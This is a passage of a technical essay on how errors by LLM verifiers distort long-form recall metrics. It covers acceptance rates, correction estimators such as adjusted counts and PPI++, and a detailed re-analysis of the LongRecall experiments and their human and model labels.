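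Something similar has happened with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer multiple-choice biology questions. A larger model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, yet the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since a model can pick the right option after bad reasoning, but the raw scores still rank the two models in the wrong order by how many questions they answer correctly.

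### More candidates, more false matches

So far $f$ has been the rate for a whole reference fact. Many metrics compare each fact with several candidates, though, and count it as covered if the verifier accepts any of them. Let $q$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a single unsupported candidate. If the decisions are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of $k$ such candidates is

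$$f_k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

For $q = 0.10$, this gives $f = 0.27$ with three candidates and $f = 0.65$ with ten, so a verifier that looks fairly accurate on single pairs can be poor at deciding whether a fact is covered. To keep $f$ at 0.05 with ten candidates, $q$ would have to be about 0.005.

Longer answers usually supply more candidates, which can raise their measured recall even if they cover no more reference facts. For an answer that covers 30% of the reference facts, with $s = 0.95$, the expected recall is 0.47 if each uncovered fact has three candidates. If the writer adds on-topic padding until each has ten, the expected recall rises to 0.74, although the answer still covers only 30% of the facts.

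How much this matters depends on the metric. Short candidate lists protect LongRecall fairly well, although its two filters give an uncovered fact two chances of a false match. The comprehensiveness graph has no such limit, so even with $q = 0.01$ an uncovered source statement has an 18% chance of a false match in a response of 20 statements, and a 45% chance in one of 60. RAGChecker and FactRBench make one decision per fact, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Their $f$ could still rise with length, since a longer answer contains more text that resembles the fact.

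### Where independence fails

The figures of 0.27 and 0.65 are probably too high for most real verifiers, because errors on the same reference fact tend to be correlated. For example, a verifier that ignores dates may accept every candidate that has the right event and the wrong year, but this flaw causes no errors on facts without dates. Suppose $q$ is 0.20 for half of the uncovered facts and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.10, but $f$ is now 0.24 with three candidates and 0.45 with ten. In the extreme case, the verifier accepts either all of a fact's candidates or none, and $f$ stays at 0.10 regardless of the number of candidates.

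Candidates also differ in quality. A filter ranks them by similarity, so the tenth is usually a weaker match than the first, and $q$ should decrease down the list. Joint prompts also break the assumption. When LongRecall's verifier receives three candidates at once, it makes one decision about the set, and its error rate could be higher or lower than that of three separate checks. It might identify one candidate as a much better fit than the others, or it might treat three irrelevant statements as support when combined.

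An experiment by Godbole and Jia shows how far the simple formula can mislead. They gave a trained verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, either the whole document or chunks of about 500 tokens, counting a claim as supported if any chunk supported it. Chunking lowered both acceptance rates, even though more chunks give the verifier more chances to accept a claim. Averaged over 14 datasets, the true acceptance rate fell from 84.0% to 79.5% and the false acceptance rate from 30.6% to 27.7%. Chunking separates pieces of evidence that support a claim only together, and it also leaves less text in each check that could mislead the verifier. This does not refute the many-candidates effect, because the experiment divided a fixed text instead of adding more. Still, an evaluator should measure $f$ on whole reference facts, at realistic answer lengths, instead of calculating it from pairs.

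### What the filter misses

A filter limits $s$ because the verifier cannot accept a candidate that it never receives. If the filter finds the right candidates for a share $h$ of covered facts, and the verifier accepts a share $v$ of those, then

$$s = hv$$

apart from covered facts that count because of a wrong candidate. With $h = 0.90$, even a perfect verifier gives $s = 0.90$, and one with $v = 0.95$ gives 0.855. In LongRecall's error analysis the filter's misses were a small part of the problem, at 2 to 4% of all sampled cases.

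Letting more candidates through raises $h$, but it also raises $f$. Suppose that going from three candidates to ten raises $h$ from 0.90 to 0.97. With $v = 0.95$ and independent errors at $q = 0.10$, $s$ rises from 0.855 to 0.92 while $f$ rises from 0.27 to 0.65. The difference $s - f$, which determines how well the metric separates good answers from bad ones, falls from 0.58 to 0.27. Letting more candidates through therefore helps only if the verifier is very good at rejecting incorrect ones.

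### Correcting the score

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the error formula can run backwards. Writing it as $r = f + (s-f)c$ and solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

For the lenient verifier this is $(0.615 - 0.28)/0.67 = 0.5$, and for the strict one $(0.425 - 0.05)/0.75 = 0.5$, so both corrected scores equal the true coverage. Godbole and Jia call the method *adjusted counts* and credit it to a 2006 paper by George Forman. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978, under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The corrected score can fall below 0 or above 1, and the usual practice is then to set it to 0 or 1, respectively. For example, a raw score of 0.20 from the lenient verifier would give −0.12, which becomes 0.

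An evaluator who only needs a pass/fail result can adjust the target instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for limits on a model's failure rate, and the same formula works for recall. A requirement of 60% true coverage becomes a measured-score threshold of $0.28 + 0.67 \times 0.60 = 0.68$ with the lenient verifier and 0.50 with the strict one. This avoids dividing by $s - f$, but when $s$ and $f$ are close, good and bad answers still get nearly the same score.

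The correction is unstable for a weak verifier because it divides by $s - f$, which is then small. If a verifier has $s = 0.60$ and $f = 0.50$, an answer with true coverage of 0.5 gets $r = 0.55$. If the evaluator estimates $f$ as 0.52, the corrected score is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The same 2-point error with the lenient verifier gives 0.485. When $s$ equals $f$, the verifier accepts covered and uncovered facts equally often, so no formula can recover the coverage from its scores.

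### How many labels it takes

An evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from facts that people have labelled. With 20 uncovered facts and a true $f$ of 0.28, the 95% range for the estimate of $f$ is roughly 0.08 to 0.48. For the lenient verifier and a raw score of 0.615, the corrected recall could then be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.61, even if $s$ is known exactly.

Estimating $f$ is harder with good systems because they produce few unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia report that people marked only 0.8% of the claims in GPT-3.5-turbo's news summaries as unsupported, so a thousand labelled claims would contain about eight from which to estimate $f$. They advise against using the system with the fewest errors to estimate $f$, because they found that the correction could then make score estimates for other systems much less accurate.

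Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, with $n$ scored facts, $m_1$ labelled covered facts and $m_0$ labelled uncovered ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left(\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{c^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket shrinks as the verifier scores more facts, which is easy to do, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. With 1,000 scored facts, 100 labels of each kind and a true coverage of 0.5, the 95% interval is about ±0.09 for the lenient verifier and ±0.07 for the strict one. For the weak verifier, with rates of 0.60 and 0.50, it is ±0.75, which is too wide to be useful. The formula also treats facts as independent, but facts from one answer share a topic and a style, so the real intervals are probably wider. Resampling whole questions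 would give better estimates of them.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels can bring the interval's total length below 0.1 in an example with $s = 0.90$, $f = 0.30$ and unlimited scored cases. But the raw score in that example equals $f$, so the corrected score is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which shortens it. At a raw score of 0.60, their formula gives a length of about 0.18 for 200 labels, and reaching 0.1 would take around 640 labels.

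Splitting the labels unequally between covered and uncovered facts reduces the variance a little. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each and use the first estimates to decide how to split the rest. For the lenient verifier at a coverage of 0.5, the variance is lowest with about two uncovered facts for every covered one, because $f$ is the less certain of the verifier's two rates.

Averaging the human labels and ignoring the verifier is sometimes the better choice. With $m$ randomly chosen labels and a true coverage of 0.5, the plain average has a variance of $0.25/m$. Even with unlimited scored facts, the corrected score has a variance of about $0.28/m$ with the lenient verifier and $0.18/m$ with the strict one. So the lenient verifier doesn't help here, although it is right about 84% of the time. Lee and colleagues had seven language models judge which of two chatbot answers people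 preferred, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to improve on the plain average.

### Alternatives to dividing

Other estimators use the same labels without dividing by $s - f$. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures how much the verifier's average differs from the human average on the labelled facts, and subtracts that difference from the raw score. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the human average using the verifier's scores, giving them less weight when the verifier is poor. It therefore relies mostly on the human labels when $s - f$ is close to zero, where adjusted counts become unstable.

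*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI has a lower variance than adjusted counts for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that well-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance possible with yes-or-no labels. In simulations with $s = 0.60$ and $f = 0.40$, intervals from adjusted counts were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The paper also tests GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges of real chatbot comparisons, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 for adjusted counts and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. But PPI++ gained little from the judges, since the 41 to 49 human labels per comparison would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide.

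### Labels from a different system

However, these alternatives assume that the labelled facts are a random sample of the facts to be scored. Suppose the labels come from a system with 80% coverage. The lenient verifier scores it 0.816, so PPI estimates a bias of only 0.016. Applying PPI to a system with 50% coverage and a raw score of 0.615 then gives about 0.60. Adjusted counts gives the correct 0.50, because its correction depends on $s$ and $f$, not on the labelled system's coverage. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

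But that advantage disappears if $s$ and $f$ differ between systems. If an evaluator estimates them once and uses them for every system, the corrected gap between two systems is the raw gap divided by $s - f$. As long as $s$ is greater than $f$, this correction preserves a wrong order and widens the gap. In the earlier example, correcting both systems with the copying system's rates leaves that system at 0.50 and gives the paraphrasing system 0.43, so the false deficit grows from 6 to nearly 7 points. With its own rates, the paraphrasing system would get the correct 0.60.

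The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology comparison, where applying Qwen's rates to both models increased Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident error but gave a 95% interval from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ with labels from both models ranked them correctly but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, and the difference between their values of $s - f$ was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

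Fiedler recommends that evaluators report $s$, $f$ and $s - f$ for each system, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when $s - f$ is low or differs between systems. For long-form recall, evaluators must then label covered and uncovered facts from every system they compare, which removes much of the saving that made a shared correction attractive.

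## The LongRecall tests on pairs of matched facts

In 2025, Ardestani and colleagues checked LongRecall's matches individually to find out how often a verifier is wrong inside a real metric. They kept the filters fixed, ran the entailment check with two language models, and compared both versions with simpler methods on three sets of questions.

### Questions and reference facts

Two of the datasets contain questions whose answers are lists. *QAMPARI* questions have 13 correct answers on average. Its creators generated the questions semi-automatically from Wikipedia tables and knowledge graphs, and people then reworded them. *RoMQA* questions are built from constraints such as "occupation = pianist" and "birthplace = Paris", and have 108 correct answers on average. In both datasets, each reference fact pairs an anchor with a sentence from Wikipedia. Ardestani and colleagues used 500 questions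 from each and had GPT-4o write the answers.

The third dataset, *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), has free-form paragraphs. Specialists in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work, then judged the answers of Bing Chat and five systems based on GPT-4. Each sentence of an answer counts as a claim. Ardestani and colleagues kept the claims that the specialists had rated at least "a bit relevant" and at least "probably correct", and sampled 200 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new answers, so that the two sides of each comparison would come from different model families.

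The ExpertQA reference is therefore a model's answer vetted by a specialist, and nobody listed what a complete answer should contain. Malaviya and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of the claims were not very relevant to the question. Some of these pass the filter as "a bit relevant", so a concise answer can lose recall for omitting a marginal one. This does little harm when testing whether matches are correct, but the recall scores would be a poor measure of completeness.

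### The methods under comparison

The tests used two word-overlap baselines. For the list datasets, *ARecall* counts a reference fact as covered if its anchor appears word for word in a generated fact. For ExpertQA, which has no anchors, *ERecall* counts a fact as covered if the longest run of characters that the two texts share, adjusted for length, scores at least 0.4. That threshold worked best among values from 0.3 to 0.8.

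The other baseline was a single-prompt judge, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash received the question, all the reference facts and all the generated facts, and assigned each reference fact to zero or more generated ones. LongRecall was run once with Gemini 1.5 Flash as verifier and once with Qwen 2.5 32B. Since only Gemini was used in both methods, the fairest way to compare LongRecall with a single prompt is to compare the two Gemini versions.

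### Which matches were checked

Ardestani and colleagues sorted the results by how many methods had made each match:

| Who made the match | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 689 | 312 | 11 |
| More than one method, but not all | 349 | 376 | 597 |
| Only the word-overlap baseline | 76 | 42 | 35 |
| Only the single-prompt judge | 1,210 | 1,461 | 923 |
| Only LongRecall with Gemini | 45 | 95 | 844 |
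| Only LongRecall with Qwen | 4 | 3 | 320 |
| No method | 3,314 | 3,126 | 294 |
| Total | 5,687 | 5,415 | 3,024 |

LongRecall calls the totals reference facts, but the ExpertQA total of 3,024 seems too high for that. It would mean 15 claims per answer, and Malaviya and colleagues limited answers to 10 claims, with an average of 5.8. The rows probably count pairs, so a reference fact appears more than once if different methods match it to different sentences. Two methods that both rightly count a fact as covered would then appear to disagree. This may be why so many ExpertQA matches were each made by only one method.

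The test cases came from two samples of these matches. The *standard set* has 900 cases and keeps the natural proportions of full agreement, partial agreement and matches found by only one method. The *challenging set* has 300 cases, half of them partial agreements and half matches found by only one method, with quotas to keep any method from dominating. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled each case.

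### The main results

Each cell gives match precision, match recall (the share of the true matches that a method finds) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

| Dataset | Method | Standard set | Challenging set |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | Word overlap | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 0.31 / 0.27 |
| QAMPARI | Single prompt, Gemini | 0.36 / 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.38 / 0.28 |
| QAMPARI | LongRecall, Gemini | 0.78 / 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.52 / 0.86 / 0.65 |
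| QAMPARI | LongRecall, Qwen | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.70 / 0.76 |
| RoMQA | Word overlap | 0.77 / 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.18 / 0.22 |
| RoMQA | Single prompt, Gemini | 0.23 / 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.52 / 0.38 |
| RoMQA | LongRecall, Gemini | 0.69 / 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.92 / 0.65 |
| RoMQA | LongRecall, Qwen | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.78 / 0.74 |
| ExpertQA | Word overlap | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
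| ExpertQA | Single prompt, Gemini | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.48 |
| ExpertQA | LongRecall, Gemini | 0.52 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.69 / 0.63 |
| ExpertQA | LongRecall, Qwen | 0.74 / 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.64 |

Both versions of LongRecall have a higher F1 than either baseline in all six comparisons. Word overlap does reasonably well on the standard list questions, where answers often repeat the exact names and it beats the single-prompt judge, but it finds almost no matches on ExpertQA.

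LongRecall and the single-prompt judge both do better on ExpertQA's challenging set than on its standard set. The table of matches suggests that this is because the challenging set has a smaller share of matches found by only one method. Such matches make up about 78% of all ExpertQA matches and the same share of the standard set, but only half of the challenging set. The rest of the challenging set consists of partial agreements, which are more likely to be right.

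F1 is also an imperfect guide to how good a *recall metric* is, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the reported recall. If each case stands for one reference fact,

$$\frac{\text{reported recall}}{\text{true recall}} = \frac{\text{match recall}}{\text{match precision}}$$

because a method with $T$ true matches to find accepts $T$ times this ratio. On the standard QAMPARI set the ratio is 0.96/0.78 = 1.23 with Gemini, so reported recall would be about 23% too high, and 1.01 with Qwen. On RoMQA the ratios are 1.36 and 1.02. The single-prompt judge would report 2.6 times the true recall on QAMPARI and 3.7 times on RoMQA.

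On ExpertQA the order reverses. Qwen has the slightly higher F1, but its ratio is 0.59, so it would understate the true recall by about two fifths. Gemini's ratio is 1.04 because its many errors happen to cancel. Either version would give an evaluator a poor list of missing facts.

### The single-prompt judge's extra matches

On the three datasets, the single-prompt judge made 1,210, 1,461 and 923 matches that no other method made. Ardestani and colleagues trace many of those on the two list datasets to *self-mapping*, in which the model matches a reference fact to itself instead of to a statement from the answer. On ExpertQA, the typical error is matching two statements that are on the same topic but make different points.

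Self-mapping is a much less interesting failure than a wrong judgment about entailment. A few lines of code could discard any match whose chosen statement does not come from the answer. If all of the judge's 1,210 extra matches on QAMPARI were self-mappings, then going by the proportions in the table, removing them would raise match precision from 0.36 to at least 0.78, which is LongRecall's figure with Gemini. On RoMQA, the same change would raise it from 0.23 to at least 0.72, slightly above LongRecall's 0.69. Some of the extra matches were surely errors of other kinds, so the real improvement would be smaller. Still, a large part of LongRecall's lead on list questions may come from a formatting problem in the baseline.

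ExpertQA is the better test for this reason. With the same model, LongRecall leads by 0.11 in F1 on ExpertQA's standard set and 0.15 on its challenging set, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 on QAMPARI. The ExpertQA lead probably reflects a real but modest advantage of checking a few candidates at a time. Dejl and colleagues, who compared whole answers, even found that a single prompt did better than pairwise entailment.

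None of the five methods is a version of LongRecall with only the entailment check removed, which would keep both filters and count every fact with a candidate as covered. The word-overlap baselines lack the semantic filter as well as the check, and the single-prompt judge has neither filter, so the comparisons don't separate the benefit of the check from the benefit of good candidates. The best evidence that the check matters is that replacing Gemini with Qwen as the verifier, with the same filters, raises match precision on the challenging QAMPARI set from 0.52 to 0.84.

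### Where the errors arise

Ardestani and colleagues also went through 50 random cases from each challenging set to find which stage had caused each error. They found no problems in fact extraction. The table gives the remaining errors as percentages of the 50 cases:

| Dataset | Verifier | False matches | Missed by the filters | Wrongly rejected by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | Gemini | 28% | 4% | 0% |
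| QAMPARI | Qwen | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| RoMQA | Gemini | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| RoMQA | Qwen | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| ExpertQA | Gemini | 28% | 4% | 6% |
| ExpertQA | Qwen | 14% | 4% | 12% |

Every false match counts as an error of the entailment check, because the verifier is supposed to reject weak candidates. Gemini accepted general terms where the reference was specific, confused a category with one of its members, and accepted answers that lacked a required technical detail. Qwen rejected valid paraphrases and alternative professional terms. It also penalized answers for additional context, which should not affect recall.

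These percentages are shares of all the sampled cases, so Gemini's 28% is not its false acceptance rate, which is the share of uncovered facts that it wrongly accepts. On the challenging QAMPARI set, Gemini's match precision of 0.52 and match recall of 0.86 are consistent with 28% false matches if about 35% of the cases are true matches. The other 65% are uncovered facts, which makes Gemini's false acceptance rate about 43% (28 out of 65). Qwen's is about 9% (6 out of 65).

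The false acceptance rate is far lower, about 5%, over all QAMPARI reference facts. LongRecall with Gemini made at most 1,083 matches on these facts with a match precision of 0.78, so at most 238 matches were false, out of roughly 4,700 uncovered facts. The same verifier on the same questions therefore has a false acceptance rate of 5%, 28% or 43%, depending on which cases are in the denominator. The error formula should use the 5% rate because it covers all the facts that the metric scored.

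With only 50 cases per dataset, the figures are also uncertain. Gemini's 14 false matches out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 42%, and Qwen's 3 out of 50 on QAMPARI with a rate of about 2 to 16%. The verifiers probably do differ on the list datasets, but on ExpertQA the difference between Gemini's 19 total errors and Qwen's 15 could easily be due to chance.

The filters may look better here than they are. The challenging set contains only pairs that some method matched, and both versions of LongRecall use the same filters. A match that the filters missed can therefore appear in the set only if word overlap or the single-prompt judge found it. The filters missed answers that stated a short fact within a long sentence, and they had trouble with alternative scientific names. Word overlap would also miss these cases.

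### Verifier quality or strictness

Ardestani and colleagues conclude from Qwen's higher F1 that LongRecall "scales smoothly with entailment verifier quality". A difference between two models is not enough to establish a smooth trend. They also do not measure verifier quality separately, so the evidence that Qwen is the better verifier is mostly the same F1 that its quality is supposed to explain.

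In all six comparisons, Qwen has higher match precision and lower match recall than Gemini. A stricter threshold would have the same effect without any improvement in judgment. It can also raise F1 if false matches were the bigger problem, as they were on the list questions. On ExpertQA, where Gemini missed nearly half of the true matches on the standard set, Qwen's F1 is higher by 0.02 on that set and 0.01 on the challenging one.

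The difference between the true and false acceptance rates helps separate the two explanations, because it cannot grow if a verifier merely accepts less of everything in equal proportion. By the same estimates as above, this difference rises from about 0.43 with Gemini to 0.61 with Qwen on the challenging QAMPARI cases, and from about 0.52 to 0.64 on those from RoMQA. So Qwen seems to be better than Gemini at telling covered list facts from uncovered ones, as well as stricter. For ExpertQA, the figures from the 50 analysed cases and those from the full set are too inconsistent for the same estimate.

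Experiments with legal citations show the need to distinguish strictness from quality. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a prompt that told models to check the cited page more closely helped them catch bad citations. But it also raised the share of good citations they rejected by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. The prompt made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". A recall metric with a similar prompt would gain match precision and lose match recall, and its F1 could rise or fall.

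### Facts that no method matched

Both evaluation sets leave out the facts that no method matched, which are 58% of the total on both QAMPARI and RoMQA. Most of these facts are probably missing from the answers. But if an answer states one in unusual wording, every method missed it, and the reported match recall does not count the miss.

Even a small number of missed matches would matter. Qwen's figures on the standard QAMPARI set imply at most about 1,030 true matches among the matches that at least one method made. If answers also covered 5% of the 3,314 unmatched facts, there would be another 166 true matches, and Qwen's match recall would fall from 0.91 to 0.78 or lower. Labelling a random hundred of the unmatched facts would have shown whether this is a real problem.

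*FactReview* (2026), a system for checking the claims in scientific papers, comes closer to such a test. It also finds candidate pairs by similarity, then judges in a separate step whether the two statements express the same proposition under the same conditions. An audit of 600 candidate pairs, including rejected ones, gave a match precision of 96.4% and a match recall of 94.1%. The audit did not cover pairs that the similarity search never proposed. The task is also narrower than entailment, since both statements have to make the same claim.

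Another limit is that each dataset has answers from only one model, so although the tests show how well the methods match individual facts, they cannot show whether LongRecall would rank systems correctly.

### Labels from another language model

Llama 3.3 70B got the job of labelling the cases after a comparison with people. Ardestani and colleagues labelled 80 pairs from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA themselves, without outside annotators, and spent three to three and a half minutes on each pair. They labelled none from RoMQA. Three language models labelled the same pairs. Agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

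| Comparison | QAMPARI | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Among the people | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Among the three models | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Majority of people and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Majority of people and Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Majority of people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Llama agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. With two possible labels, its kappas correspond to at most about 5 disagreements in 80 pairs on QAMPARI and 7 on ExpertQA. That is enough agreement to distinguish an F1 of 0.86 from 0.52, but not to interpret the differences of 0.01 and 0.02 between the verifiers on ExpertQA, where perhaps one label in eleven is open to dispute.

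Most of the disagreements were pairs that people accepted and models rejected. If Llama's labels share this tendency, they favour the stricter verifier, and people would have accepted some of Gemini's "false" matches.

Language models may also share mistakes with the verifiers they grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several automatic judges with human labels on nine benchmark samples. On all seven samples that used graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the people. When Jev, a fast classifier, was confidently wrong on those seven, the language models gave the same answer in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The size of the effect may differ for coverage, which is a yes-or-no decision, but shared errors would make the verifiers in LongRecall look more accurate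 than they are.

### What counts as covered

Ardestani and colleagues give six examples of disagreement between people and models, one for each type they identified:

| Reference fact | Generated answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location of the town of Pittston, including Luzerne County | Describes the location correctly but leaves out the county | Match | No match |
| Finneas O'Connell's producer credit for Billie Eilish's "Bad Guy" | Describes his general role across her music videos | Match | No match |
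| The Apui Mosaic, a conservation area | Describes the municipality of Apui | No match | Match, for some models |
| Effects on investment inflows and job creation | Discusses lost market access and economic uncertainty | Match | No match |
| A duty to communicate value conflicts and to explain the basis of ideals | Covers only the communication | Match | No match |
| Some workers "may not be able to claim compensation for dismissal" because of their illegal status | The Labour Relations Act applies only to legal employment | No match | Match |

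The LongRecall paper describes such disagreements as differences of interpretation, not systematic errors. But a tendency for one side to accept what the other rejects is systematic, whatever its cause. The examples are also few, since the kappas between the human and model majorities imply at most about 11 disagreements across both datasets, or perhaps two for each of the six types.

Under the rule that the whole hypothesis has to follow, the models are right about the county, the song, the economic effects and the ethical duties. A general role in someone's music videos does not establish who produced a particular song, and economic uncertainty does not establish anything about jobs. The people seem to have applied a looser standard, closer to whether the answer deals adequately with the same point. This makes the agreement figures harder to interpret, because they measure how closely Llama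 follows that standard, which differs slightly from the entailment that the verifier is supposed to check.

Leniency is easiest to justify for the missing county. In QAMPARI, the anchor answers the question, and the Wikipedia sentence is evidence for it. If the question asks for towns with a certain property, the county is incidental, and rejecting the match counts a town as omitted even though the answer named it. The county is essential if the question is about counties, but a verifier given only the two statements can't determine which kind of question was asked. The fix is to include the question in the prompt or to remove incidental details from the reference.

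Partial coverage is easier to handle by splitting reference facts before the check than by judging it during the check. The ethics example contains two duties. Splitting them into two reference facts gives a recall of one half, which seems fair, while a single yes-or-no decision must give either full credit or none. However, splitting gives a point with many parts more weight than a simple one. Chen and colleagues argue that a flat list of independent yes-or-no checks also loses the order and grouping of an answer's content.

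The legal paraphrase, like the chemist's inference about ferrous sulfate, depends on the reader's background knowledge. The answer entails the reference fact only for someone who knows that the right to compensation comes from the Labour Relations Act, so accepting the match is defensible if the metric is meant to score answers for lawyers. But the Apui case looks like a plain error, because a town and a conservation area are different things even if they share a name.

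Other evaluations have also found models stricter than people. Language models assigned stricter labels than human assessors in the TREC 2024 tests of AutoNuggetizer, and Pradeep and colleagues recommend calibration. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model judge of legal answers wrongly rejected 10.8% of all cases (15% of the answers people considered correct) and wrongly accepted 0.9% (3% of those people considered incorrect). Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but underspecified, like the description of Pittston.

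*Beyond Questions* (2026), which tests what models know by comparing their statements with reference statements, proposes a more lenient criterion for recall that gives partial credit for equivalent expressions. This seems like the wrong remedy, because an equivalent expression entails the reference fact and should get full credit. If the verifier rejects it, that is the verifier's error. Partial credit makes more sense where part of the content is missing.

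### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have rerun the LongRecall tests with newer verifiers. Both verifiers date from 2024, and current models may well make fewer errors of both kinds. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the same problem, though on different data.

Models still differ in strictness. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) had three open models label scientific claims. Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 33.7% of the 858 claims with a "Support" label, and Llama 3.1 did so for 24.0%. Mistral was more lenient and answered "Support" for 179 claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen3. Replacing one of these models with another in a recall metric would probably cause a shift much like the one between Gemini and Qwen in LongRecall.

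Newer models can also be good at rejecting contradictions but worse at detecting missing information. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted only 1.18% of the claims that a decision contradicted, the lowest rate of the seven, but it accepted 9.55% of those that the decision did not mention. The second figure matters more for recall, because an answer that fails to cover a fact has usually omitted it rather than contradicted it.

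The case against single prompts looks weaker with recent models. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash check whether students' chemistry answers contained particular points, which is close to a recall check with the whole answer as the premise. The models judged the points either one at a time or all together. On 121 answers, judging them together changed accuracy by −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 percentage points, differences small enough to count as parity. But each answer had only about seven points to check, and the models did not have to say which sentence contained each point, so there was much less room for the mix-ups that Ardestani and colleagues saw.

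Judging facts together can still shift the scores. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, a judge that scored facts one at a time agreed with people on completeness about as well as two people agreed with each other, over 257 items. The study's main scores came from a more generous version that judged facts in batches, so the paper reports them as upper bounds. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), a fact-by-fact check of 50 answers about patients' records also reached roughly the level of agreement between two human annotators. Both results suggest that a current model can judge whether a text covers a fact about as consistently as a person can, at least when the prompt and the subject are fixed in advance.

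## Tests on whole answers

The LongRecall tests score individual matches. Other studies take a metric's result for a whole answer, or its average over many answers from one system, and compare it with known omissions or human judgments. These comparisons are closer to how evaluators use the metrics. But a wrong result can come from the fact extraction, the filter, the entailment check or the scoring formula, so most of these tests are less informative about the entailment check.

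### Responses with known omissions

Dejl and colleagues tested their three comprehensiveness metrics on WikiContradict and ConflictBank, two datasets from 2024. Both contain questions, background texts that contradict one another, and responses that reflect a known part of those texts. A good metric should detect the omission when a response gives only one side of a conflict.

The labels in both datasets limit what a response's comprehensiveness score can reasonably be, but they don't give a correct score. The main measure, the *label match rate*, is how often a metric's scores stay within those limits. Each metric ran on five open models from 2024 and 2025: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

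The graph of pairwise entailments did worse than both the single prompt and the question-answering version with every model on both datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. Which of the other two metrics did better depended on the dataset and the model. On WikiContradict, the single prompt did better with four models, and there was no significant difference with gpt-oss-120b. On ConflictBank, question answering did better with both gpt-oss models and Qwen, the single prompt did better with Llama 4, and there was no significant difference with Llama 3.3.

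Averaged over both datasets, the best single-prompt result was 0.85, with Llama 4, and the best question-answering result was 0.81, with gpt-oss-20b. But the question-answering version varied least across models, with a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.044 for the single prompt. With five models, these figures imply that the best and worst models differ by roughly 0.02 for question answering and 0.1 for the single prompt. With its weakest model, the single prompt therefore probably scores lower than question answering.

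To find out why, Dejl and colleagues read a small random sample of ConflictBank outputs from gpt-oss-120b, where the single prompt trailed by the most. Given ConflictBank's long texts, the model sometimes failed to match a source statement with an equivalent one in the response because the wording differed. This entailment error makes recall too low. The question-answering version avoided it because the model usually extracted consistent answers from both texts, however they were phrased.

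A score can stay within the limits even if the metric has identified the wrong omission. Dejl and colleagues therefore also took 50 WikiContradict cases and looked for errors in the lists of covered and missing statements, using the best model for each metric:

| Metric | Fully correct outputs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise entailment | 48% | 35–61% |
| Question answering | 66% | 52–78% |
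| Single prompt | 88% | 76–94% |

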